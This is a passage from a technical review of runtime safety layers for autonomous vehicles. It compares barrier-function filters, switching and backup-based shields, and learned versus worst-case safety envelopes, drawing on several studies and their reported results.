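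$$\min_u\; \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

with $u$ also within the limits of the brakes and steering. In most vehicle models $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. With a single command there is nothing to search for. In the example, the solution is the lower of the policy's proposal and the limit. At 43.3 m a proposal to hold speed becomes braking at 3 m/s², and a proposal to brake at 4 m/s² passes unchanged.

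When the layer can both steer and brake, which safe action is closest to the policy's depends on how the layer compares a degree of steering with a unit of braking. Sahin and colleagues, whose learned safe set covers a range of tracks and friction coefficients, divide each steering or braking correction by the largest one available of that kind. A different weighting would give a different mixture of steering and braking.

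The barrier condition works only with a suitable $h$. Suppose a designer used the gap alone, $h = d$. Then $\dot h = -v$, and the acceleration does not appear in the condition. At 20 m/s with a gap of 19 m, the car would have to slow down instantly to satisfy the condition, which no command can achieve. Kim and colleagues warn that a geometric constraint alone does not guarantee that the car will have a command that prevents a later violation. Including the stopping distance in $h$ solves this, because even at the boundary the condition requires no more braking than the car can deliver.

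As with the fixed braking rules, the guarantee assumes that the braking figure is right. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on the solver finishing in time and that the layer needs a fallback for when the solver fails. According to *Contingency Planning*, advanced vehicle designs usually combine the methods, correcting small deviations with a barrier condition and switching to a backup when no command satisfies it.

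### Barrier layers in real cars

In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier layer that controls only the steering. Their safe set contains the combinations of sideways position and heading at which the whole car is inside the lane. This region has sharp corners, which a barrier function cannot have, so they replaced it with the largest ellipse that fits inside a simplified version of the region.

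A person drove the test car on a closed track at 6, 8 and 10 m/s and tried to steer out of a 3.5 m wide virtual lane whose edges they could not see. The layer recalculated the steering 200 times a second and kept the car in the lane at all three speeds. Sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s², although the steering angle sometimes changed abruptly. The car sometimes went slightly outside the ellipse that approximates the safe set, because the model ignored tyre slip and flexing in the steering. It still stayed in the lane because the ellipse is smaller than the true safe set. The researchers say higher speeds would need a model that includes the tyres.

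Even the closest allowed command can be a large change. Sahin and colleagues tested a full-size car with a professional driver who was trying to leave a marked corridor. In each cycle, the safety layer compared up to 129 candidate commands and applied the nearest one that kept enough margin. If none did, it used a recovery policy that steers and brakes at full strength.

While the car was moving, the layer changed the driver's command 84.1% of the time. It intervened 99% of the time near the boundary and 15% of the time in the 10% of states with the largest margin. When it intervened near the boundary, the steering it applied matched the driver's direction only 12% to 37% of the time, so it often reversed the command. A driver who is trying to leave the track produces far more interventions than a reasonable policy would. But the layer also intervened 74.2% of the time in simulation, with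 a controller the researchers had tuned to go too fast.

How often the layer intervenes also depends on the assumed grip. In a simulation sweep, it intervened 92% of the time at the lowest assumed grip and 60% at the highest. Dallas and colleagues describe less intervention from their own learned barrier, which filtered a driver's inputs on an oval. It mostly accepted the driver's steering and throttle on the straights and intervened mainly in turns and near the edges.

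### Crossing the boundary between updates

The guarantee of the least-restrictive switch assumes that the layer can react at the exact moment the car reaches the boundary, but a real layer checks the state at intervals and holds each command until the next check.

Suppose a layer checks ten times a second and the car is 33.4 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The margin is still slightly positive, so the switch lets the policy's command to hold speed through. By the next check, the gap is 31.4 m and the car is outside the safe set. It brakes fully but still hits the wall at 4.8 m/s.

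Borquez proposes a boundary that leaves room for exactly one interval. The method treats the unsafe states as a new failure set and calculates which states could reach them before the next check. For that short time, it assumes that the policy's command and the disturbance both do as much harm as possible:

$$V_{\Delta t}(x) = \min_{u,\,w}\; \min_{\tau \in [0,\Delta t]} V(x(\tau)).$$

The layer switches to the safe control when $V_{\Delta t}$ reaches zero. If the car in the example can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the expanded boundary is at 36.0 m when the layer checks every 0.1 seconds and at 44.2 m when it checks every 0.4 seconds. Designers often choose a margin by trial and error instead, and that margin may be too small or larger than necessary.

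Borquez tested both boundaries on the small simulated robot car in the enclosure with four obstacles. The car's driving controller ignored the obstacles, so only the safety layer could steer it away from them. Each row below covers 100 runs per boundary, and the overlap is the median, across failed runs, of each run's deepest collision.

| Time between checks | Safe runs, plain boundary | Safe runs, expanded boundary | Overlap, plain boundary | Overlap, expanded boundary |
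|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

The expanded boundary prevented most of the collisions, but 14 to 33 of every 100 runs still failed, even though the paper includes a proposition that the boundary guarantees safety. Sensor errors cannot explain these failures, because the simulation gave the layer the exact state and an exact model.

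One step of the proof explains this. When the car has crossed the expanded boundary but not the true one, the safe control takes over, and the proof relies on the original guarantee that this control works. That guarantee assumes the control is adjusted continuously, but the layer in the simulation also holds each safe command for a full interval. A robot passing between two obstacles may need to reverse its steering halfway through an interval and cannot. The car facing the wall would not have this problem, since full braking is the right command throughout. Borquez acknowledges the mismatch and concludes that the method does not provide a guarantee in practice.

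Calculation errors may also contribute. With checks every 0.1 seconds, the median overlap was 7.5 mm, less than the 20 mm between points on the grid that stores the safe set. Surprisingly, the expanded boundary worked better with less frequent checks. Borquez suggests this is because the margin grows with the interval between checks, but the driving controller never behaves as badly as the calculation assumes, so some of the extra margin is left to absorb other errors.

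*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists other ways to allow for the interval. A layer can shrink the safe set by the furthest the state could move in one cycle. It can also simulate the proposed command for one cycle, or compute every state the car might reach in that time. Simulating the proposed command is less cautious than assuming the worst one, so in the example a proposal to hold speed would pass until 35.3 m instead of 36.0 m.

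### Predicting the escape

A predictive layer simulates the car's next few seconds to check that an escape manoeuvre remains, so it needs no stored map of the safe set. The Munich group's layer, for example, plans a fail-safe trajectory in every cycle. Backup-based layers simplify the search by fixing the escape manoeuvre in advance, for example braking in lane or moving to the shoulder.

Kim and colleagues compare three backup-based layers in a common notation. Each layer needs a fallback manoeuvre and a small terminal set in which the fallback can keep the car safe indefinitely, such as stopped in a permitted place. A candidate trajectory follows the policy for a time $T_S$ and then the fallback for a time $T_B$. It is valid if the car avoids the failure set throughout and ends in the terminal set.

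Model predictive shielding, the scheme from the first wall example, tests a single candidate, with $T_S$ equal to one control cycle.

The layer called gatekeeper tests many values of $T_S$ up to a search limit $T_H$ and keeps the longest valid one:

$$T_S^*(x) = \max\{\, T_S \in [0, T_H] : \text{the candidate with } T_S \text{ is valid} \,\}.$$

The policy stays in control as long as $T_S^*$ is above zero.

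A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) combines the fallback with a barrier condition. Its $h(x)$ is the smallest margin the car would have if it began the fallback immediately. The layer solves a quadratic program for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies a constraint at each of many points along the predicted fallback. The fallback only defines the safety envelope, and the car may never carry it out.

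Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper's filter-inactive set, the states in which it leaves the policy alone, contains that of model predictive shielding:

$$I_{\text{MPS}} \subseteq I_{\text{GK}}.$$

The proof is short. One control cycle is among the times that gatekeeper considers, so whenever the single candidate passes, gatekeeper finds it too.

The result for Backup CBF is weaker because it shows only that gatekeeper's set contains the interior of the Backup CBF set. The interior consists of the states where Backup CBF is inactive and would also be inactive in all nearby states from which the fallback works. From such a state, the car can follow the policy for a short time without triggering a correction, and the fallback still works at the end of that time, so gatekeeper has a valid candidate. This argument doesn't apply at the edge of the set, where the next instant might already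 require a correction.

The longer search helps when the policy is about to reach a place where the fallback works better. Suppose the car is 30 m behind a parked van at 20 m/s and the policy is steering into the empty neighbouring lane, which takes 1.2 seconds. Braking now or one cycle later would fail, but braking after 1.2 seconds would work because the car would no longer be behind the van. Model predictive shielding would reject this plan, while gatekeeper would accept it. For a car driving straight at a wall, the longer search makes no difference, because if braking would still work after two seconds of the policy's driving, it would also work now.

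Accepting it leaves the car with no working fallback for those 1.2 seconds if something changes, so its safety depends on the policy completing the manoeuvre and on the neighbouring lane staying empty. The layer also has to predict what the policy will do. This is easy when the policy outputs a trajectory several seconds long. A policy that produces one steering command per camera image is much harder to simulate, because the layer would have to predict the images too.

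Kim and colleagues tested the three layers on a simulated five-lane motorway. The car held 10 m/s in a clear lane while another vehicle moved in the next lane. The fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials with different starting conditions.

| Layer | Share of time the policy kept control | Average computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
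| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 3.6 ms |

The car completed the task with every layer. But the planned path was clear, so every intervention was unnecessary, and a layer that did nothing would also have scored 100%. The test therefore measures how conservative the layers are, not how well they prevent crashes. The driving controller was conventional rather than learned. Panagou, who took part in the comparison, also helped develop gatekeeper.

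In a second scene, with real danger, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor with one side pocket while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once, then drove to its goal. With the other two layers, it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. The driving controller was in control 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper, 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with Backup CBF.

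Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper loses its advantage if the search limit is too short or the tested times are too far apart. All three layers also depend on the fallback. A poor fallback works from fewer states, so the layer has to intervene more.

### Early corrections against late overrides

A barrier layer intervenes earlier and more gently than a switch. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested whether this makes a difference to the person whose commands the layer corrects. Their layer uses $Q(x,u)$, the learned margin after a command $u$, and applies the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

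$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the current margin that must remain after one cycle. The researchers prove that this is a barrier condition in discrete time if $Q$ is exact.

They used $\gamma = 0.7$ and 30 cycles a second, so the margin could shrink by 30% per cycle. This is much less restrictive than the rate of 1 per second used above. A car that holds 20 m/s towards a wall loses 0.67 m of margin per cycle, and the rule would allow this until the car is 35.6 m from the wall, only 2.3 m before the switch acts.

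The study took place in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. The 83 participants drove a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower car. Each person drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the barrier layer (29 people), a switch that overrode them at the last moment (29) or no layer (25), and then for another five minutes without help. Participants knew only that they might receive assistance. Both layers used the same neural network to judge safety, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rule for intervening.

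| Assisted session | Barrier layer | Last-moment override |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the layer intervened | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's command | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The barrier layer intervened about 50% more often, but its corrections were much smaller, measured as the combined change in steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The car's movements were also significantly less jerky.

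Drivers with the barrier layer almost never crashed or left the track, and they had significantly fewer failures than drivers without a layer. They also had fewer than drivers with the override, but that difference could have been chance. The barrier layer's clear advantage over the override was that drivers felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of people who drove without a layer.

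Drivers rated the override as less predictable than unassisted driving, but this is weak evidence because their answers to the two predictability questions hardly agreed. Lap times did not differ significantly. Both assisted groups became slower in the final session, perhaps because they had come to rely on the layer, or perhaps by chance.

The rule also applies to a learned policy because it depends only on the proposed command, but the survey answers do not, since a policy has no sense of control to protect. To see how $\gamma$ affects the driver's control and comfort, Oh and colleagues also ran the layer with a trained overtaking policy in place of the human drivers, testing ten values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.9 for ten minutes each. As $\gamma$ rose, the ride became smoother, but the layer changed the policy's commands more. A value of 0.7 gave the best balance when they weighted the size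 of the changes, the smoothness of the commands and the jerkiness of the ride equally. Developers of driverless cars might weight these differently, since passengers notice the jerks but not the changes to the policy's commands.

The smoothness may not carry over fully to a learned policy. The researchers expected smooth results partly because people can turn a wheel and press a pedal only so fast, and commands that stay close to a smooth input tend to be smooth too. A neural network can propose hard left in one cycle and hard right in the next, so the closest allowed commands might also jump. Unlike a policy with fixed parameters, people can also adapt to a layer during a session, and these drivers saw arrows on the screen that showed each correction.

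One finding from the implementation applies directly to learned policies. The layer's safety record was unsatisfactory when it searched all possible commands for the closest one that the network rated as safe. Such a search can select a command that the network has wrongly rated as safe. Oh and colleagues therefore restricted the search to 2,000 commands on the line between the driver's command and the fallback's. The chosen command may not be the closest allowed one, but errors in $Q$ do less harm.

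*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies the same rule to a learned policy that controls a robot hand. The researchers collected training data with the safety layer running, so the network learned from the same mix of filtered and unfiltered commands it would meet in use. This addresses the problem in the CarGoal tests, where the layer took the vehicle into positions missing from its training data.

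### Returning control to the policy

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in the original Simplex architecture stays in control permanently once it takes over. That may suit a machine that can stop and wait for an engineer, but a car in traffic needs a rule for resuming normal driving.

If the layer returns control as soon as the policy's proposal passes, control can switch rapidly back and forth between them, which engineers call chattering. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s at the shortest gap the layer allows, and the follower's policy keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². The layer checks every 0.1 seconds and brakes fully, at 6 m/s², whenever a proposal fails. Braking for 0.1 seconds adds about 2 m to the margin, and accelerating for roughly 0.3 seconds uses it up. The car would repeat this pattern about 2.5 times a second.

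The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter test for returning control than for taking it. If the layer in this example required 5 m more margin before it returned control, it would brake for about 0.3 seconds and the policy would then drive for about a second. Control would still alternate, though more slowly, because the policy's proposed speed would still be too high for the gap.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a ratio for the same purpose. Its backup controller keeps the machine in a region shaped like an ellipse in two dimensions, and returns control only when the state is inside a smaller copy of that region. With a ratio of 0.5, the smaller copy would be about 71% as wide, because the function that defines the region grows with the square of the distance from its center.

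Phan and colleagues describe two tests for returning control to the learned policy. The layer can require the state to be a set distance from the point of takeover, as they did for a simulated rover among obstacles. It can also simulate the policy for a number of cycles and return control only if no takeover would occur in that time, as they did for a balancing pendulum and an artificial pancreas. Neither test affects safety, because the layer still checks every proposal after returning control. In their experiments, the exact distance or number of cycles made little difference. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) uses a stricter standard, returning control once the policy can stay safe by itself from then on.

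A barrier layer needs no separate test, because its correction shrinks to zero as the policy's proposal approaches the allowed range, so control returns without a jump. Vörös and colleagues observed this in their lane-keeping car. In the car-following example, a barrier layer with a rate of 1 per second that allowed for the leader braking at 8 m/s² at any moment would settle at the leader's speed with a gap of 28.3 m. The safe set requires only 8.3 m, so the smoother ride takes up 20 m more road.

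Another way to soften the transition is to mix the safe command in before it is necessary. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) suggested this because a controller chosen only for performance can cause excessive switching. Cao and colleagues use a weight $\lambda$ that rises from 0 to 1 with the estimated risk:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,\pi(x) + \lambda\, u_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

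With a weight of one half, a proposal to hold speed and a safe command to brake at 6 m/s² average to braking at 3 m/s². Mixing is less suitable for steering. If the policy proposes passing an obstacle on the left and the safe command is to pass it on the right, the average steers the car straight into it. Cao and colleagues point out that a mixture of two commands within the actuators' limits is also within those limits, but staying within them does not keep the car clear of the obstacle. They tested the method on simulated control tasks and a real balancing pole, not on a car.

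None of these rules helps when the policy would repeat its mistake. For example, if the car has stopped in front of a wall and the policy still proposes driving forward, a test that simulates the policy will fail every time, and the car will stay stopped.

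## Do learned safety areas do better than fixed ones?

In most published comparisons, a layer with a learned envelope intervenes less than one with a fixed envelope and lets the car drive faster. The learned envelope does not reliably prevent more collisions, and the fixed one was at least as safe when its assumed worst case covered the test traffic.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

A fair test should compare two layers that differ only in their safety area. Both should supervise the same driving policy in the same traffic, with the same fallback manoeuvre and rule for intervening. If one layer can only brake and the other can also change lanes, the second may avoid more crashes even if its safety area is worse.

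Results should cover collisions, interventions and lost progress, because a parked car causes no collisions and a layer that does nothing never intervenes. To count needless interventions, researchers have to rerun each case with the layer switched off. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports such reruns for 100 cases at a simulated junction. The layer prevented every collision but also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

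Traffic is the hardest part to get right, because recorded drivers cannot react to the car and simulated drivers react according to formulas. A safety layer fitted to the same formulas will predict simulated drivers better than it would predict people.

### A trigger that depends on the policy

A fixed envelope treats a short gap as dangerous whether the policy is about to brake or to accelerate. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a trigger that takes the policy's behaviour into account. It compares how safe the car can expect to be under the policy, $Q_\pi$, with how safe it would be under the best alternative, $Q_{\text{best}}$. The layer takes over when

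$$Q_{\text{best}}(s) - Q_\pi(s) > c.$$

Both values are expected totals of safety points over the next nine seconds. The car earns 5 points for every 0.75-second step without a collision and no points after a collision, and each step counts 5% less than the one before. The highest possible total is 46, and the researchers set $c$ to 1. Suppose the best alternative carries no risk, but the policy might crash the car 4.5 seconds from now. That crash would lose the car 19.5 points, so the layer takes over if the probability of the crash is above about 5%. For a crash in the first step, the limit is about 2%.

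The layer estimates these totals by simulating 1,200 possible futures before each decision. It starts with the policy's own choices and explores others, such as braking or changing lanes, only if the policy's choices seem likely to turn out poorly. To predict what other drivers will do, it compares each driver's behavior so far with 500 candidate models and gives more weight to the models that match.

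The researchers tested the safeguard on a simulated three-lane motorway where the other drivers aimed to follow only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the car ahead. They used two driving policies: the Gipps car-following model, which stays in its lane, and a human-like model that also overtakes. They compared their safeguard with one based on RSS and one based on reachable sets. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds.

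| Policy and emergency manoeuvres | Safeguard | Collisions | Hard brakes | Interventions per 1,000 km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps, braking only | RSS | 61 | 666 | 92.6 | 56.2 km/h |
| Gipps, braking only | Policy-adaptive | 54 | 420 | 58.3 | 59.3 km/h |
| Gipps, braking and lane changes | Reachable set | 66 | 687 | 96.3 | 56.2 km/h |
| Gipps, braking and lane changes | Policy-adaptive | 43 | 28 | 51.0 | 59.3 km/h |
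| Human-like, braking and lane changes | Reachable set | 106 | 1,227 | 167.7 | 57.5 km/h |
| Human-like, braking and lane changes | Policy-adaptive | 78 | 416 | 80.5 | 60.6 km/h |

The policy-adaptive safeguard had fewer collisions and interventions in every pair. The difference of seven collisions in the first pair could easily be due to chance, but the larger differences in the other two pairs are less likely to be. In the second pair, the adaptive safeguard changed lanes about 340 times and the reachable-set safeguard about six times. The reachable-set method assumed worst-case behavior from nearby vehicles, which ruled out many lane changes that would have avoided a collision.

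The two safeguards therefore differed in their escape manoeuvres as well as their triggers, and the test cannot separate the two effects. The intervention figures also include only hard brakes and lane changes, leaving out gentle braking, which the adaptive safeguard could use but the RSS one could not. The simulated drivers followed the same formulas as the candidate driver models, which gave the adaptive safeguard an advantage it would not have among real drivers.

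Because the traffic was unusually aggressive, the researchers also estimated collision rates for natural driving. They weighted each crash by how much more or less likely its traffic situation $x_i$ would be on a real road:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here $I$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the situation's probability in natural traffic and $q$ is its probability in the simulation. For the three pairs in the table, the adaptive safeguard reduced the estimated rate from 8.0 to 4.8, from 4.1 to 2.4 and from 2.2 to 1.4 collisions per million kilometres. In the first pair, the number of crashes differed by about a tenth, but the estimated rate differed by 40%. A few heavily weighted crashes probably account for much of that discrepancy.

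The adaptive safeguard combines a learned estimate with a fixed rule, RSS. To keep it from intervening too often, Cao, Xu and colleagues allowed it to act only when the gap to the car ahead was shorter than the RSS distance. Within that distance, the learned estimate determines whether it intervenes. Both driving policies were hand-written formulas, which a computer can simulate thousands of times a second, unlike a neural network that drives from camera images.

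### Learning what other drivers will do

Another way to use data is to keep the reachability calculation or barrier condition and learn only what other drivers are likely to do. This can change the envelope a lot. In the earlier car-following example, whether a 5 m gap was safe depended entirely on how hard the leader might brake.

In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) assumed that sensible drivers avoid situations they could not escape from. They fitted a barrier condition to recordings of drivers weaving through highway traffic, so that the recorded manoeuvres mostly satisfied it. Then they solved the reachability game again, but allowed the other driver only actions that left the car able to satisfy the condition. The car therefore has to be safe against anything a responsible driver might do, rather than every action that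 is physically possible.

Over a two-second horizon, the usual worst-case calculation classified 10.92% of the states on the grid as unsafe, and the learned version classified 9.77%. The learned unsafe region was narrower because drivers in the next lane usually stay there. The researchers also tried two fixed assumptions, that both cars brake fully or that both keep their current velocity. Each classified more states as unsafe, about 12%, but still missed about 1.5% that the worst-case calculation had caught.

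The researchers then calculated safety values for recorded traffic on a Los Angeles motorway. The median was 4.04 with the worst-case assumption and 4.17 with the learned one, but the fifth percentiles, at the dangerous end, were almost the same (0.24 and 0.23). A safety layer intervenes mainly when the value is low, so the learned assumption might change few interventions on this road. The recordings contain no collisions, and the researchers did not test either version in a moving car.

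### Who has to avoid whom?

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, learned how two drivers share the work of avoiding each other. Let $h$ be the safety margin between two cars. It changes at a rate $r_0$ if neither driver does anything, and the drivers' actions add $r_1$ and $r_2$. The barrier condition for the pair is

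$$r_0 + r_1 + r_2 \ge -\alpha h.$$

The researchers split this into one condition for each car $i$:

$$r_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 + \alpha h) \ge \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0.$$

If each car meets its own condition, the pair meets the joint one. When $\gamma_i = 0$, the cars share responsibility for the joint condition equally, and a positive $\gamma_i$ gives car $i$ a larger share.

Suppose the two cars' actions together must add 4 m/s to the rate at which the margin changes. With equal shares, each car contributes 2 m/s. If the rear car has $\gamma = 1$ and the front car has $\gamma = -1$, they contribute 3 m/s and 1 m/s. A worst-case layer requires its own car to supply all 4 m/s and to offset the most the other driver could subtract. If the other driver could subtract 3 m/s, the car must contribute 7 m/s.

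A neural network learned each car's share of responsibility from driving recorded in Boston, using a picture of the scene and the positions and speeds of the two cars. It assigned more responsibility to the following car than to the one in front. The researchers then tested three versions of the layer in 120 ten-second simulations. The driving policy had learned to imitate human driving, and the researchers added 1 m/s² of acceleration to make it irresponsible.

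| Result | Worst case | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (researchers' measure) | 290.2 | 309.2 | 307.8 |
| Recorded human driving that broke the condition | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |

The worst-case layer tied with the learned one for the fewest violations. But it covered 6% less distance and spent almost three times as long off the road, so its caution about other cars led to a different kind of failure. If the violation rates count simulations, the worst-case and learned layers each had violations in one of 120, and equal shares had them in three. These are too few to show that learned shares are safer than equal ones. Equal shares also allowed slightly more progress than learned shares, so most of the gain in progress came from dropping the worst-case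 assumption, which requires no learning.

### Checking whether the assumption still holds

A learned assumption about other drivers is dangerous when somebody drives differently. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built a layer that looks for this and becomes more cautious when it happens. Its model treats driving as a game in which one driver leads and the other adapts. The probability of a sequence of actions $\mathbf{u}$ depends on how much reward $R(\mathbf{u})$ it would bring the driver in speed, comfort, progress and safety:

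$$P(\mathbf{u}) \propto e^{\beta R(\mathbf{u})}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how well the other driver fits the model. A high value means the driver almost always chooses the most rewarding actions, while a value close to zero means all actions are about equally likely. The layer continually re-estimates both $\beta$ and who is leading from the other driver's actions. It then discards very unlikely actions and uses the range of the remaining ones to look up the matching backward reachable tube of unsafe states. When a driver stops fitting the model, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, the range widens and the tube grows back towards its full worst-case size.

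The researchers compared this adaptive tube with the full one. Both layers had the same planner and override rule, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available. Each figure in the table is the average number of time steps under override across 20 simulated interactions.

| Other driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adaptive tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adaptive tube |
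|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With drivers who followed the model, the adaptive tube reduced overrides by 80% at the roundabout and by about two thirds on the highway. With drivers who ignored the car, it had almost no advantage, as intended. Neither layer allowed a collision, but 20 runs without one are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, so the test is much better evidence about interventions than about safety.

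When the researchers removed the estimate of $\beta$, so that the layer relied completely on its model, 25% of the interactions with inattentive drivers ended in a collision. The layer overrode the planner for only 11.3 steps on average, so measuring interventions alone would have made this version look like an improvement.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. The drivers still entered the adaptive tube, though less often than the full one. Even a tube based only on the actions each driver went on to take was more cautious than real driving. This is partly because the calculation assumes the other driver could use the most extreme of those actions at any moment, in whichever way is worst for the car.

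### Learning another driver's limits during the drive

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model of other drivers. The system records each driver's accelerations and fits the smallest ellipse around them. It calculates where the driver could go with any acceleration inside the ellipse, and enlarges the ellipse when a new acceleration falls outside it.

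The starting ellipse was deliberately small, covering accelerations of about ±0.2 m/s² along the road. Over the system's four-second planning horizon, that leaves a driver's position uncertain by about 1.6 m in either direction. The worst-case version assumed ±3 m/s², which gives 24 m.

These sets constrain a planner rather than override it. The planner computes a fast trajectory and a cautious one that share their first few steps. Only the cautious trajectory has to avoid everywhere the other drivers could go. The researchers tested the planner against a recording of a motorway driver who cut across several lanes, with three runs at each of 11 starting distances.

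| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Closest gap | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted path per driver | 27.3% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m | 3.21 m/s³ |
| Worst-case sets, two trajectories | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m | 7.08 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, two trajectories | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m | 3.13 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, one trajectory | 0% | 14.28 m/s | 5.61 m | 10.23 m/s³ |

When the planner used two trajectories, the car drove 23% faster with the learned sets than with the worst-case sets, and the ride was smoother. But an older planner that used the same learning method with only one trajectory was slower than the worst-case version. How a planner uses the sets can therefore matter as much as whether they are learned or worst-case.

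At the higher speed, the system also left a smaller gap, 1.48 m compared with 6.53 m for the worst-case version. This was enough for the recorded driver, who could not respond to the car. If a driver held steady for a minute and then swerved harder than ever before, the swerve would fall outside the ellipse, and the system would enlarge the ellipse only after the swerve had begun. The researchers say their safety proof depends on drivers staying within the learned sets. When they made the position and speed measurements much noisier, the system slowed to 15.9 m/s, about the same speed as the worst-case version.

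### Cruise control with learned policies

The studies above rarely used learned driving policies. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five safety layers on 12 cruise-control policies, 11 of them learned from recorded data. In some tests the simulated car was heavier than normal, in some it drove uphill, and in some it was heavier, drove uphill and had weaker brakes and a weaker engine. The car ahead either braked or repeatedly stopped and started.

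An episode lasted up to 50 seconds and counted as safe if the car always stayed at least 3 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel behind the leader, which is 33 m at 20 m/s. To set the learned margin, the researchers measured a simple model's errors in predicting the car's next state over 500 recorded steps, and took a value that covered 90% of the errors. This added about 9 cm to the required gap. The adaptive version recalculated the margin during the drive, but the margin could not fall below its starting value.

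| Layer | Safe episodes out of 2,400 | Average change to the command |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, one car model | 1,785 | 0.0177 |
| Learned margin, fixed before the drive | 2,133 | 0.0172 |
| Learned margin, updated during the drive | 2,262 | 0.0183 |
| Larger fixed margin, about 45 cm | 2,287 | 0.0188 |
| Barrier condition, worst of eight car models | 2,375 | 0.0179 |

The worst-case layer, which planned for the worst of eight car models, kept the car safe in the most episodes, and its changes to the policy's commands were slightly smaller on average than the adaptive layer's. In a separate timing test, the adaptive layer's simulations ran 21% faster, but it kept the car safe in 161 of 180 episodes, compared with 170 for the worst-case layer.

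The conditions favoured the worst-case layer, because its eight models included the mass, slope and actuator strength of every car in the test. An engineer cannot count on having such models for a car with a loaded trailer or worn brakes. None of the layers allowed a collision, so the differences are in following distance. The layers also used different rules to limit the policy's commands. When the researchers changed only the learned margin, the number of safe episodes rose from 1,993 to 2,102.

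Updating the margin during the drive was less clearly useful. In another test of 180 episodes, the researchers first tuned each method on separate data. A fixed margin kept the car safe in 162 episodes and the adaptive layer in 158, a difference that could be chance. An update rule like the one in ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold after each miss, kept the car safe in 157. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their evidence does not show a general advantage for adapting during the drive.

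### Unfamiliar roads

The Fail2Drive benchmark, which pairs familiar routes with altered ones, is a harder test. *AutoAgent0* (2026) put several safety layers around one learned driver, SparseDriveV2, without retraining it. One layer braked when the car violated the RSS minimum distance. Another slowed the car when the driver's scores for its candidate trajectories were too close together, which suggests uncertainty. With each layer, the driver ran 80 familiar and 80 altered routes once.

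The RSS layer successfully completed 66.2% of the familiar routes and the uncertainty layer 60.0%. On the altered routes, they completed 45.0% and 32.5%. The learned trigger did worse than RSS even on the altered routes, where a warning about unfamiliar scenes should have been most useful. Both layers completed fewer routes than the learned driver alone, partly because slowing down does not get a car past an obstacle. The study tested only one kind of learned trigger, and each layer could replace the driver's trajectory only if the replacement scored better on a fixed set of criteria.

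AutoAgent0 itself completed 82.5% of the familiar routes and 85.0% of the altered ones. It is a hybrid of fixed rules and learned models. The rules check each trajectory from the learned driver for collisions, road edges, time-to-collision and progress. If every trajectory fails, a vision-language model chooses an escape, such as driving around the obstacle or reversing, and the same rules check it before the car carries it out.

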